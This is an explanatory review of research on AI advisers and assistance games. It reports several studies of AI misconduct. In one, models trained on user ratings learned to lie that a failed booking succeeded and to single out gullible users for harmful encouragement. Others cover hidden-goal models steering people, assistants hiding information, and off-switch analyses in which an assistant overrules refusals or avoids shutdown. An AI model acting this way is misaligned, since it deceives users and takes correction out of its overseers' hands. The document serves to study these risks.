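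Elmalech and colleagues also tried an adviser that gave slightly worse but more intuitive advice. When *x* was 1.6, it recommended offering about 11, which loses only 0.2 points on average, while an offer of 60 loses 7.2. With this adviser, the share of offers close to the best one rose to 40 percent for *x* below 2 and 64 percent for *x* above 2, and players' expected profits also rose. For some values of *x*, both advisers gave the same advice, but players followed the intuitive adviser more often. The researchers suggest that it had gained their trust. An adviser that chooses its advice partly for how people will react is beginning to steer them, although here it steered them towards their own goal.

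People are still reluctant to take good advice. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two recent experiments in which 89 people used seven artificial advisers less than they could have.

### Advice that people follow only in part

Good advice can make people worse off if they follow only some of it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a small decision problem, which we can picture as a walk. The traveller can turn left to a café worth 0.5 points or right towards a junction. At the junction, the right turn leads to a viewpoint worth 1 point and the left to a dead end worth −1. On her own she would go to the café, but if she reached the junction, she would pick a direction at random.

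An assistant that knows the best route suggests turning right both times. Suppose she accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her average result is then

(1 − α)/2 + α²

A person who always accepts the assistant's suggestions gets 1 point. If she accepts each suggestion only a quarter of the time, she averages 0.44 points, less than the 0.5 she would have got without help, because she sometimes takes the first suggestion, ignores the second and ends up at a dead end. The suggestions help her only if α, the probability that she accepts each one, is above one half.

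Being able to refuse each step separately doesn't protect her here, because the first step is a good idea only if she also takes the second. An assistant that planned for her actual acceptance rate would suggest the café whenever α was below one half. Dieckow and Murena prove that such an assistant never leaves people worse off on average than no assistant, if its model of them is correct. Earlier *adherence-aware* planning accounts for how often people follow advice. Their method extends it by estimating the acceptance rate and the person's own habits during the task.

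In simulations of a user finding a way across a grid, the assistant did worst when it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions. In another test, the user became less willing to accept suggestions as the task went on, and the assistant could also say nothing. It learned to save its suggestions for the situations where they mattered most. No real people took part, and the assistant modeled users as equally likely to follow good and bad suggestions.

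### Proposals that are hard to judge

A good proposal may also take too much work to evaluate. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) notes that people may ignore helpful advice if reconciling it with their own view takes more effort than they will tolerate. A programmer might reject a large rewrite that would improve the code, for example, because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu and colleagues built this into a model called *ProSE* (proposal-based sequential assistance), in which the user accepts a proposal with probability

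P(accept) = σ(κ · [ΔV − ρ · g(d)])

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in De Peuter and Kaski's user model. ΔV is how much the user would gain, *d* is the size of the change, and g(d) is the effort of evaluating a change of that size. The parameter ρ measures how much this effort deters the user, and κ measures how decisively the user responds to the difference between gain and effort.

In one of their examples, the gain equals the size of the change, but the effort grows with its square. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives:

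| Size of change | Gain | Cost of evaluating it | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

The largest change would benefit the user most, but the user almost always refuses it. An assistant that took every refusal as a sign of dislike would conclude that the user didn't want the improvement, even though a series of smaller proposals might have achieved it.

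The last column illustrates the proof by Zhu and colleagues that users will probably refuse the most informative proposals. It gives the *Fisher information*, which measures how much a response reveals about ρ:

κ² · g(d)² · p · (1 − p)

where *p* is the chance of acceptance. The product p · (1 − p) is largest when acceptance is a toss-up, which happens here at size 2. But ρ multiplies g(d), so it affects the response to a large change more than the response to a small one. At size 2, the factor g(d)² is still growing quickly enough to outweigh the small loss from a less even chance. The information therefore peaks at a larger size, about 3 in this example, where the user refuses more than four times out of five.

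Zhu and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which the user moves along a shared corridor that splits into four branches, one leading to the user's preferred goal. The assistant can make five proposals. When proposals were hard for the user to evaluate, an assistant that planned two proposals ahead, taking into account what it would learn from the user's responses, reached the preferred goal in 51.5 percent of 200 runs. The best assistant that planned only one proposal ahead reached it in 21.5 percent, because it kept proposing distant points that the user refused. An assistant that was given the user's goal and how hard proposals were for the user to evaluate succeeded in 99 percent of runs.

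The more elaborate planner had no advantage when evaluation took less effort. The simulated users followed exactly the formula the planner assumed, so the result shows how useful a correct model would be but doesn't show whether real people fit this one.

One assumption is particularly doubtful. In ProSE, people who find a proposal hard to judge tend to refuse it. Zhu and colleagues base this on research showing that people prefer to leave things as they are, but the people who answered questions about films did the opposite and accepted what they couldn't check. A more general version of the formula, which the researchers give before they add evaluation costs, can describe both habits:

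P(accept) = σ(κ · ΔV + λ)

where λ is negative for someone who refuses by default and positive for someone who accepts by default. Suppose a user accepts 97 percent of proposals that would make no difference. Then λ is about 3.5 and, with κ = 1, a proposal would have to leave this user 3.5 points worse off before a refusal became as likely as an acceptance.

### Approving an agent's actions

Software developers now face such choices all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

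An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. While the testers worked on a coding task, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that automated check the default in place of asking users. Mistakes in the test environment also would not damage the testers' own projects, so real users might be more careful. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval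 fatigue".

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work. One likely reason is that a plan describes what the program will build, and users know whether they want that. Judging a command takes technical knowledge and close attention, and requests to approve commands can come hundreds of times a day. If this explanation is right, people are much better at rejecting bad proposals when they are asked a few questions about goals than when they are asked many questions about methods.

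### What makes a veto effective

The ability to refuse a suggestion protects people only if they can judge it. Jones and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only if people had been confident in their original answer. Those who knew little about a question were as easy to talk into a wrong answer as a right one. Previewing the result can help people judge a suggestion. De Peuter and Kaski's traveller, for example, sees how much walking a new sight would add. Dividing a large change into smaller ones can also help, as long as the person would be happy to stop after any of them.

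Judging advice also takes time and effort. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites studies in which people relied less on wrong advice when the system prompted them to think first, or when checking became more worthwhile. People often disliked being made to deliberate, so a company that wants satisfied users may leave such prompts out. Time alone is not enough, since participants whom Mishra and colleagues made look at each car for at least 20 seconds still accepted most of the wrong verdicts.

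Independent information is probably more useful than an explanation from the adviser, because the explanation can repeat the mistake that led to the bad advice. *Is That Clear?* also cites a study in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. An optimistic baker could check past sales, and someone choosing a treatment could ask a second doctor who hasn't heard the first one's opinion.

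If people can undo a decision, as the traveller can by removing a sight from her plan, they get another chance to refuse. Nobody can undo an operation, so people ought to be more careful with advice that is hard to reverse. Luettgau and colleagues had language models rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and combined the ratings into one measure of the stakes. But they found that people were about as likely to report following high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice.

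Designers therefore can't assume that people will save their attention for the most important decisions. They can help by asking for approval less often and making clear when a step is permanent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its experiment suggests they will do this better if they haven't already approved 50 harmless commands.

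## When knowing a person's biases becomes manipulation

If an assistant knows why someone refuses good advice, it can put the advice in a form they will accept. It could also use that knowledge to get bad advice accepted. De Peuter and Kaski's warning about exploited biases therefore applies to their own method, AIAD. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, because exploiting a bias can be the easiest way to get the response that AIAD's planner is optimizing for.

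### Three responses to an optimistic baker

Take again the baker who expects to sell 45 croissants a day when sales average 40. Suppose that baking 40 instead of 45 would be worth 10 points a day to the bakery, and baking 43 would be worth 6. If the assistant just suggests 40, the baker will probably refuse. The assistant could instead:

- *inform* the baker, by showing the sales records and suggesting 40;
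- *accommodate* the bias, by suggesting 43 and leaving the forecast alone;
- *exploit* the bias, by mentioning that a hotel might place a large order tomorrow and suggesting 40 today to save flour. The hotel did enquire, but the chance of an order is one in fifty. Most bakers would ignore it, but this one overrates it and agrees.

Suppose the user model makes these predictions:

| Advice | Chance of acceptance | Gain if accepted | Expected gain |
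|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest 40 and nothing else | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Inform | 60% | 10 | 6.0 |
| Accommodate | 80% | 6 | 4.8 |
| Exploit | 90% | 10 | 9.0 |

A planner that maximises inferred reward will mention the hotel. Its reward function depends on the state of the bakery, what the baker does and what happens next, but not on the baker's reasons. So 40 croissants score the same whether the baker has understood the sales figures or been swayed by a remote possibility.

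This table leaves out a further benefit of informing. A baker who learned the true average could bake 40 every day without help, so showing the records once would be worth an average of 180 points over a 30-day month. But AIAD treats biases as fixed, so the baker in the planner's simulations is just as optimistic the next morning, and showing the records adds only the first day's 6 points. A user model in which people learn would correct this, and it would also have to predict how soon the baker stops believing in the hotel.

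In De Peuter and Kaski's experiments, the assistant had little opportunity to exploit people's biases because it could only suggest an action. The nearest equivalent was leading the traveller to a distant garden by way of a sight halfway there. But De Peuter and Kaski also envisage advice that pushes a person's reasoning in a general direction, which would give an assistant many more ways to exploit a bias.

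### What the AIAD objective permits

AIAD's objective permits all three responses. It penalizes exploitation only if the result is worse under the reward function the assistant has inferred. If that estimate is wrong, the baker could normally catch the mistake by refusing, but exploitation gets around the refusal. Someone could also replace the reward function, for example with a flour supplier's profits. The same user model would then help the assistant find bakers it could talk into making 50.

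A designer could rule out exploitation by letting the assistant give only advice that the person would still accept after hearing why the assistant chose it. The baker would still accept advice explained with "I'm showing you these figures because you plan for 45 and sell 40", but not advice explained with "I mentioned the hotel because you overrate unlikely orders." The rule allows accommodating a bias if the baker hears that 40 would be better and still prefers to try 43 first.

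This rule has to limit which advice the planner may consider. If exploitation only lowered the planner's score, the planner would still choose it whenever the reward outweighed the penalty. It is also safer to give the baker the explanation and see what the baker does than to rely on the user model's prediction, which may be wrong.

The hotel remark is manipulative, even though the bakery gains from it, under the definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). The paper defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. It distinguishes *process harm*, which manipulation always causes, from *outcome harm*, which it may or may not cause. The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses outcomes. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, it prohibits exploiting people's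 vulnerabilities only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so a baker who ended up richer would have little basis for a complaint.

### Hiding information to help someone

So far, the assistant has had only an estimate of what the baker wanted. But even an assistant that fully shares a person's goal can have a reason to control what they see. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study assistance games in which neither the person nor the assistant sees everything. An action is *observation interference* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but left the person better informed.

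In one example, someone wants to install CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips, and asks the computer for a list of versions. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those work with the other software on the machine. The person can see which are available, while the assistant can see which are compatible. The assistant can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list before the person sees it. This gives it 2^10, or 1,024, possible actions, including removing nothing. Installing a version that works earns one point.

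Suppose six versions are available and two are compatible. With the full list, the person picks a working version a third of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, the person can take the list at face value and succeed every time.

This seems to contradict a standard result in decision theory, that extra information never makes a rational person's decisions worse. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy. The short list is more informative than the full one to someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, because it shows which versions work. They prove there is always a best joint strategy in which the policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if single actions do.

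Their other results show when an assistant needs to hide something:

| Situation | Can the best result require hiding information? |
|---|---|
| The assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't | No, if the person plays optimally |
| The assistant knows more and can't tell the person | Yes, as with CUDA |
| The assistant knows more and can send messages freely | No, if the person plays optimally |
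| The assistant needs to learn a preference, and the person simply picks what they like best at the moment | Yes |
| The same, but both can send messages freely | No |
| The person makes Boltzmann errors | Yes, even if neither knows more than the other |

Free communication removes much of the problem in theory. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter for assistants that can send text, because reading messages takes time and people misunderstand them.

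In one hypothetical example, a person is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors. Her assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics chips. To learn which she prefers, it makes one of the computers in her current choice look like a graphics machine and watches what she picks. She loses at most one point now, and the information helps the assistant make a choice worth ten points later. AIAD also used suggestions to learn about people, but those were real options, whereas this assistant misrepresents a computer when it could have asked her what she prefers.

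The case of Boltzmann errors is closer to the baker's. Someone must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. The full manual explains which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary explains only which is better. With β = 1, a person who reads the summary compares an expected 4 points with 0 and chooses correctly 98 percent of the time, for an average of 3.93 points. A person who reads the manual almost always chooses correctly when the difference is 7 points, but only 73 percent of the time when it is 1 point. Their average is 3.86 points, so the assistant withholds the manual.

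The summary's advantage is under 2 percent, and it depends on the Boltzmann rule's assumption that people are careless when little is at stake. It reverses for a less reliable person: with β = 0.5, the same formula gives 3.71 points for the manual and 3.52 for the summary. Such a small advantage would be a weak reason to withhold the manual from anyone, but an assistant that took its user model literally would act on it.

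A simulated shopping task shows a larger effect. There are five products, each with two features that have random values between 0 and 1, and a product is worth the sum of the two. The person sees one feature of every product. The assistant sees the other feature of two products, and can hide products from the person. Emmons and colleagues simulated 30,000 games for each setting. At the two extremes of human reliability, the averages follow directly from the rules:

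| Products hidden | Person picks at random | Person always picks the best they can see |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| One | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Four | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If someone picks at random, the assistant does best by hiding every product but one, though the person technically still makes the final choice. The lower an assistant rates someone's judgement, the more reason it has to take over in this way. A careful shopper whose judgement it underestimates loses more than a tenth of the value they could have had.

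Sharing the person's goal can also make an assistant more open. In another of the paper's examples, the assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, running it would lose half a point on average, so the person shouldn't. With a log, the person can run the experiment only when the installation worked, and gain half a point on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log will reveal its own failures.

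### Learning to manipulate for approval

Training an assistant to earn good ratings gives it an incentive to hide its failures. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models' objective was approval, and nobody gave them a harmful goal. But approval differs from the user's own objective whenever the user likes a response that is bad for them.

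In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to provide it.

The researchers then changed the second setting so that most users responded well to honest advice and only 2 percent would still reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these few users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without those hints. Training on ratings was enough for the language model to learn whom it could exploit, even though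 nobody had built a model of people's biases.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding conversations from standard safety training had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

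The experiments used simulated users and small models, mainly one with eight billion parameters, so they don't show how often this happens in commercial products. But the 2 percent result makes the simplification less important, because a model could learn to manipulate a few people even if nearly everyone gave sensible ratings.

AIAD avoids this problem because its reward depends on the quality of the plan, and acceptance alone adds nothing to that reward. But acceptance would be much easier for a company to measure than quality. If a company tuned an adviser to get more of its advice accepted, the adviser would have the same incentive as the models in these experiments.

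### Experiments with hidden goals

An assistant with a hidden goal can easily steer real people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025), 233 people considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

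A neutral version of the assistant had instructions to act for the user's benefit. Another had a hidden goal that earned it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: shifted towards a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
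| Purchases: shifted towards the good option | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Emotional problems: shifted towards a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotional problems: shifted towards the good option | 28% | 12% | 13% |

The harmful shifts include people who moved from one harmful option to another. Giving the model a list of tactics made no significant difference, so someone who wants to use a language model to manipulate people may only need to give it a goal. Most participants didn't notice the manipulation. Of those who discussed purchases with the hidden-goal version, 87 percent found it helpful and only 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though nobody asked them about this directly. The situations were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money.

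Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 10,101 people in nine studies across the UK, the US and India. Participants learned about a question of public policy, finance or health, either from one-sided information cards or from Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. The researchers told one version of Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics, and gave another only the goal and instructions not to deceive or make things up. Afterwards, participants could back their opinion with a commitment, including one involving money.

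The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between subjects and between countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A safety test that counts only such tactics could therefore miss the most effective influence.

In both experiments, the researchers gave the model a goal that was not the participant's. The results show what a misused or badly designed assistant can do to people, but not how often an assistant that shares their goal would manipulate them.

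Sabour and colleagues' trial does not show how much knowing a person's biases adds to an assistant's influence, because no version of the assistant lacked the participants' personality scores. Akbulut and colleagues cite conflicting earlier findings. In one study, messages tailored to a psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while in another, personalisation had only small effects and the amount of factual information mattered more. A personality profile is also much less specific than an estimate of how far a particular baker's forecast is off.

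### Standards for advisers

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) drafts a passage on advice for the documents AI companies publish to describe how their models should behave. The draft describes the AI as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It says the AI can gently point out biases as something anyone in the person's position might face. If the AI raises a concern that goes beyond the question, it should say so. When a decision is unusually important, the AI can ask whether the person should be making it quickly, alone or with so little information.

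An adviser that followed this draft would inform the baker, perhaps by mentioning that most shop owners hope for a good day and that the records average 40. The draft forbids raising considerations in a manipulative way, which excludes the hotel.

It also offers a less reliable rule of thumb, that the AI should decide whether to challenge how someone sees a decision by asking whether they would thank it, now or in hindsight. The baker might well be grateful for the hotel remark after a profitable month, and the models that Williams and colleagues trained became manipulative by pursuing users' thanks, so gratitude can't replace the requirement to be open about reasons.

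The draft also lets the AI have its own view of what is good for society. In one sample conversation, it recommends more computing power for a company's safety research and admits that it is thinking partly of society. The AI therefore has a second objective that the user may not share, but the user at least knows about it and can discount the advice.

Forethought tried four scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development. The safety team can't rule out that a new model is deceptive, but competitors are not pausing. The author thinks a good adviser would point out that the executive's belief in the company's superior safety culture is self-serving and hard to check, and would ask what evidence would make them pause. The author judged the models' answers "fairly bad". They analysed the competition in detail but rarely mentioned biases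 or questioned how the executive was deciding. Their advice to a product manager who wanted to change careers was acceptable.

One person did this work in a few days and compared the answers with their own idea of an ideal answer, so it is weak evidence about the models. It suggests that the models failed to mention the executive's bias when they could have, which is the opposite of manipulation.

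Manipulation differs from honest advice in how it depends on the facts, even though all advice influences people. Even an honest adviser has to decide which month's sales to show the baker, and chooses them with some idea of the effect. But Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. If sales had really averaged 45, the records would have confirmed the baker's plan, whereas the hotel remark would have worked equally well if baking 40 had been a terrible idea.

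Some cases, such as giving the baker an order form with 40 already filled in, neither inform nor mislead. Many people would leave the number as it is. The shortened list of CUDA versions is similar. A label reading "compatible versions only" and a button to show the rest would keep the benefit of the short list and let the person overrule it. Emmons and colleagues similarly suggest that assistants be open about when they interfere and that users be able to override them.

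Users can't enforce such standards alone, because they rarely notice when an assistant breaks them. An outside tester could send an assistant the same request from several invented users who differ only in their apparent weaknesses. Williams and colleagues did this with two almost identical users, and the difference in the model's advice revealed targeting that was not visible in its average scores.

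## Does uncertainty keep an assistant correctable?

If a person refuses an adviser's suggestion, the suggestion has no effect. An assistant that can act needs a reason to accept a refusal, and a fixed goal gives it a reason to resist. Russell points out that a robot can't fetch coffee once it has been switched off, so even a robot without a survival instinct does better at its task if nobody can switch it off.

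Supporters of assistance games think that uncertainty about the goal gives an assistant a reason to accept correction. If it is unsure what the traveller wants, her attempt to stop it is evidence that it was about to do something she would dislike. Since its aim is to serve her, it should then stop.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this argument with a single decision. Suppose an assistant is considering a boat tour that it can't cancel after booking. The tour is worth U to the traveller, compared with doing nothing. She knows U, while the assistant has only a probability for each possible value. It has three options:

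- *act* without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of U;
- *switch itself off*, which is worth 0;
- *wait*, by proposing the tour and letting her either allow it or switch the assistant off.

If she judges perfectly, she allows the tour only when U is above zero, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the value of either of the other two options, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the tour could turn out either well or badly.

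Suppose an assistant is considering an action whose value to a person is +2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. Waiting for her approval has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, because she blocks the action if it would be bad for her. The assistant therefore doesn't need to be programmed to obey, since waiting serves her best.

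This works only if her decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the assistant would learn nothing about U from being switched off, and waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the tour is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 2 − 0.3 × e × 3 = 1.4 − 2.3e

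This falls below 0.5, the value of acting, once *e* exceeds about 0.39. The limit is much lower for a more confident assistant:

| Probability that the tour is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the assistant acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.00 | 1.20 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.50 | 1.40 | 39% |
| 90% | 1.50 | 1.80 | 14% |
| 99% | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |

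An assistant that is 99 percent confident books the tour, because booking is worth 1.95 and waiting for someone who errs 20 percent of the time is worth about 1.58. An assistant that is completely certain will wait only for someone who never errs. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the confidence is justified.

Sometimes the assistant would be right to ignore the person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

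They also considered people who follow the Boltzmann rule, making fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 1, the traveller would refuse the good tour 12 percent of the time and allow the bad one 5 percent of the time. For the assistant that is 70 percent sure, waiting is then worth 1.19, compared with 0.5 for acting alone. The assistant that is 99 percent sure still acts alone, because waiting is worth 1.74, which is less than acting alone is worth.

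For a belief about U that follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance *v*, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = v · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrides the assistant's best guess. The first term is large when the assistant is uncertain and the person's approval closely tracks the action's value. The second term is the value that would be lost if the person's overrides were random.

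A person's approval can be a poor guide to whether an action is good. Suppose someone allows 97 percent of good actions and 86 percent of bad ones. These are roughly the rates at which people approved ordinary requests and a dangerous command in Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. If the assistant is 70 percent sure that an action is good, waiting for this person's approval is worth 0.58 and acting without it is worth 0.50. If the assistant is 90 percent sure, acting without approval is slightly better.

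A designer could make the assistant less certain than the evidence warrants, so that it waits more often. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the assistant less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, because it can no longer tell which one to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as requiring "a fine balance".

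Asking also takes the person's time. When the assistant is 99 percent confident, even a perfect judge improves the result by only 0.03, so an assistant that takes her time into account may not ask. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind the off-switch result: that the game is played once, that the person is rational, and that feedback is free. Small changes to these assumptions can produce an assistant that resists correction.

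### A bias as a reason to overrule someone

The same calculation creates a problem for any assistant that infers biases and can also act. Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to buy the traveller a ticket for a distant garden, with the same values and probabilities as the boat tour. It thinks she may ignore everything more than 500 metres from her route. If she does, she will refuse the garden whatever it is worth to her, so waiting for her decision is worth nothing. Otherwise she judges perfectly, and waiting is worth 1.4.

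Let *b* be the probability that she has the bias. Waiting is worth 1.4 × (1 − b), so the assistant buys the ticket without asking once it is more than 64 percent sure of the bias. The same threshold applies if it asks first and she refuses. Above 64 percent, it concludes that she probably refused because of her bias and buys the ticket anyway.

In De Peuter and Kaski's simulations, the assistant identified this bias with 95 percent accuracy after two interactions, so it could easily become confident enough to overrule a refusal. If it is wrong and she judges perfectly, ignoring her leaves her 0.9 worse off on average.

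Understanding people's biases therefore makes an assistant a better adviser but can make it less willing to accept correction. It often can't confirm from behaviour alone that a refusal came from a bias. Whoever chooses the assistant's hypotheses about human error partly decides which refusals it will respect.

### Obedience and performance

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an assistant that receives a series of orders. At each step, the person orders one of several actions. The assistant uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then takes the action that looks best. *Obedience* is the probability that it follows the order, and its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying.

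An assistant can improve on a person's orders only by sometimes disobeying them. Milli and colleagues proved that, if the assistant's model is correct, the best assistant never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person never errs. In their simulations, the assistant obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. It eventually gained more from disobeying people who made more mistakes, but these gains took longer because those people's orders were less informative.

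This changes if the assistant doesn't know about something the person cares about. Suppose it scores restaurants by price and formality, and the traveller can choose between a cheap, casual one, an expensive, formal one, and one exactly halfway between them on both measures. She orders the middle one because it is quiet. No weights on price and formality make the middle restaurant better than both of the others, so the assistant can't explain her order and may disobey the first time she gives it.

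In the simulations, assistants with missing features like this were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made assistants more obedient, and the assistants still learned to do better than by following the person's orders. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving an assistant too many features rather than too few.

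If an assistant's model of someone's preferences leaves something out, more orders from that person won't necessarily reveal the omission. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) notes that such an assistant can go on making mistakes indefinitely. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, asked Hadfield-Menell whether an assistant could tell an irrational person from one who knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell replied that in at least some cases it couldn't.

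Milli and colleagues suggest a partial check for missing features. Their preferred assistant acts on whichever preferences make the orders so far most probable. If its list of features is complete, an estimate based on a single order should nearly always lead it to follow that order. So it can obey for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and calculate how often an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to follow that order. If there are too many exceptions, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

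Another advantage of this assistant is that its decisions don't depend on how error-prone it assumes people are, unlike those of the theoretically best assistant. Milli and colleagues conclude that assistants should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

### When the assistant starts from the wrong assumptions

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to accept correction. An assistant chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The person has one of two equally likely objectives, and there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign:

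| | Safe action | Risky action | Risky action, as the faulty assistant scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First objective | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second objective | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty assistant is still uncertain which objective the person has, but it scores the risky action higher under both, so an order to do something else doesn't change its choice. An order to shut down doesn't either, because the assistant scores being off at 0. In 5 percent of games, the assistant is faulty and the person has the second objective. These games lower the average score across all games by 2.5 points. Since no game can earn more than 2 points, the expected result is negative whatever the person does.

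The original theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the assistant's beliefs about the objective are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effect of errors in those beliefs to future work. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, so the switch shouldn't depend on everything else being right.

Carey considers an assistant with a built-in rule to shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe action and, if the assistant disobeys, order it to shut down. This earns 1 point when the assistant works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But the rule fails if the assistant can avoid the situation in which the shutdown switch works. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because the assistant then switches itself off even when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would lose by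 shutting down works only if avoiding the switch would leave it worse off, because the assistant will avoid the switch for even a tiny benefit.

Carey also objects to Milli and colleagues' trial period. Suppose an error leaves an assistant unable to tell two actions apart, and it always carries out the worse one. During the trial it will seem to predict the person's orders perfectly, and afterwards it will keep doing the wrong thing. If the better action was shutting down, it will never shut down. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

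An assistant can also be uncorrectable without any programming error. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, if the literal assistant started out more than two-thirds sure that the person wanted the tall shape, nothing the person could do would stop it from building that shape, even though it was still uncertain.

### Learning enough to stop deferring

Even an assistant that starts out very uncertain becomes more certain as it learns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the argument was meant to convince Russell's group at Berkeley that their approach to AI safety won't work.

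In the boat tour example, waiting for a traveller who errs 20 percent of the time is worth 0.94 to an assistant that is 70 percent sure the tour is good. If the assistant could instead block the off switch, watch her until it knew whether she would enjoy the tour, and book it only if she would, this would be worth 1.4, ignoring any loss from watching. An assistant that is still uncertain can therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off now, if it expects to learn enough later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could create this incentive.

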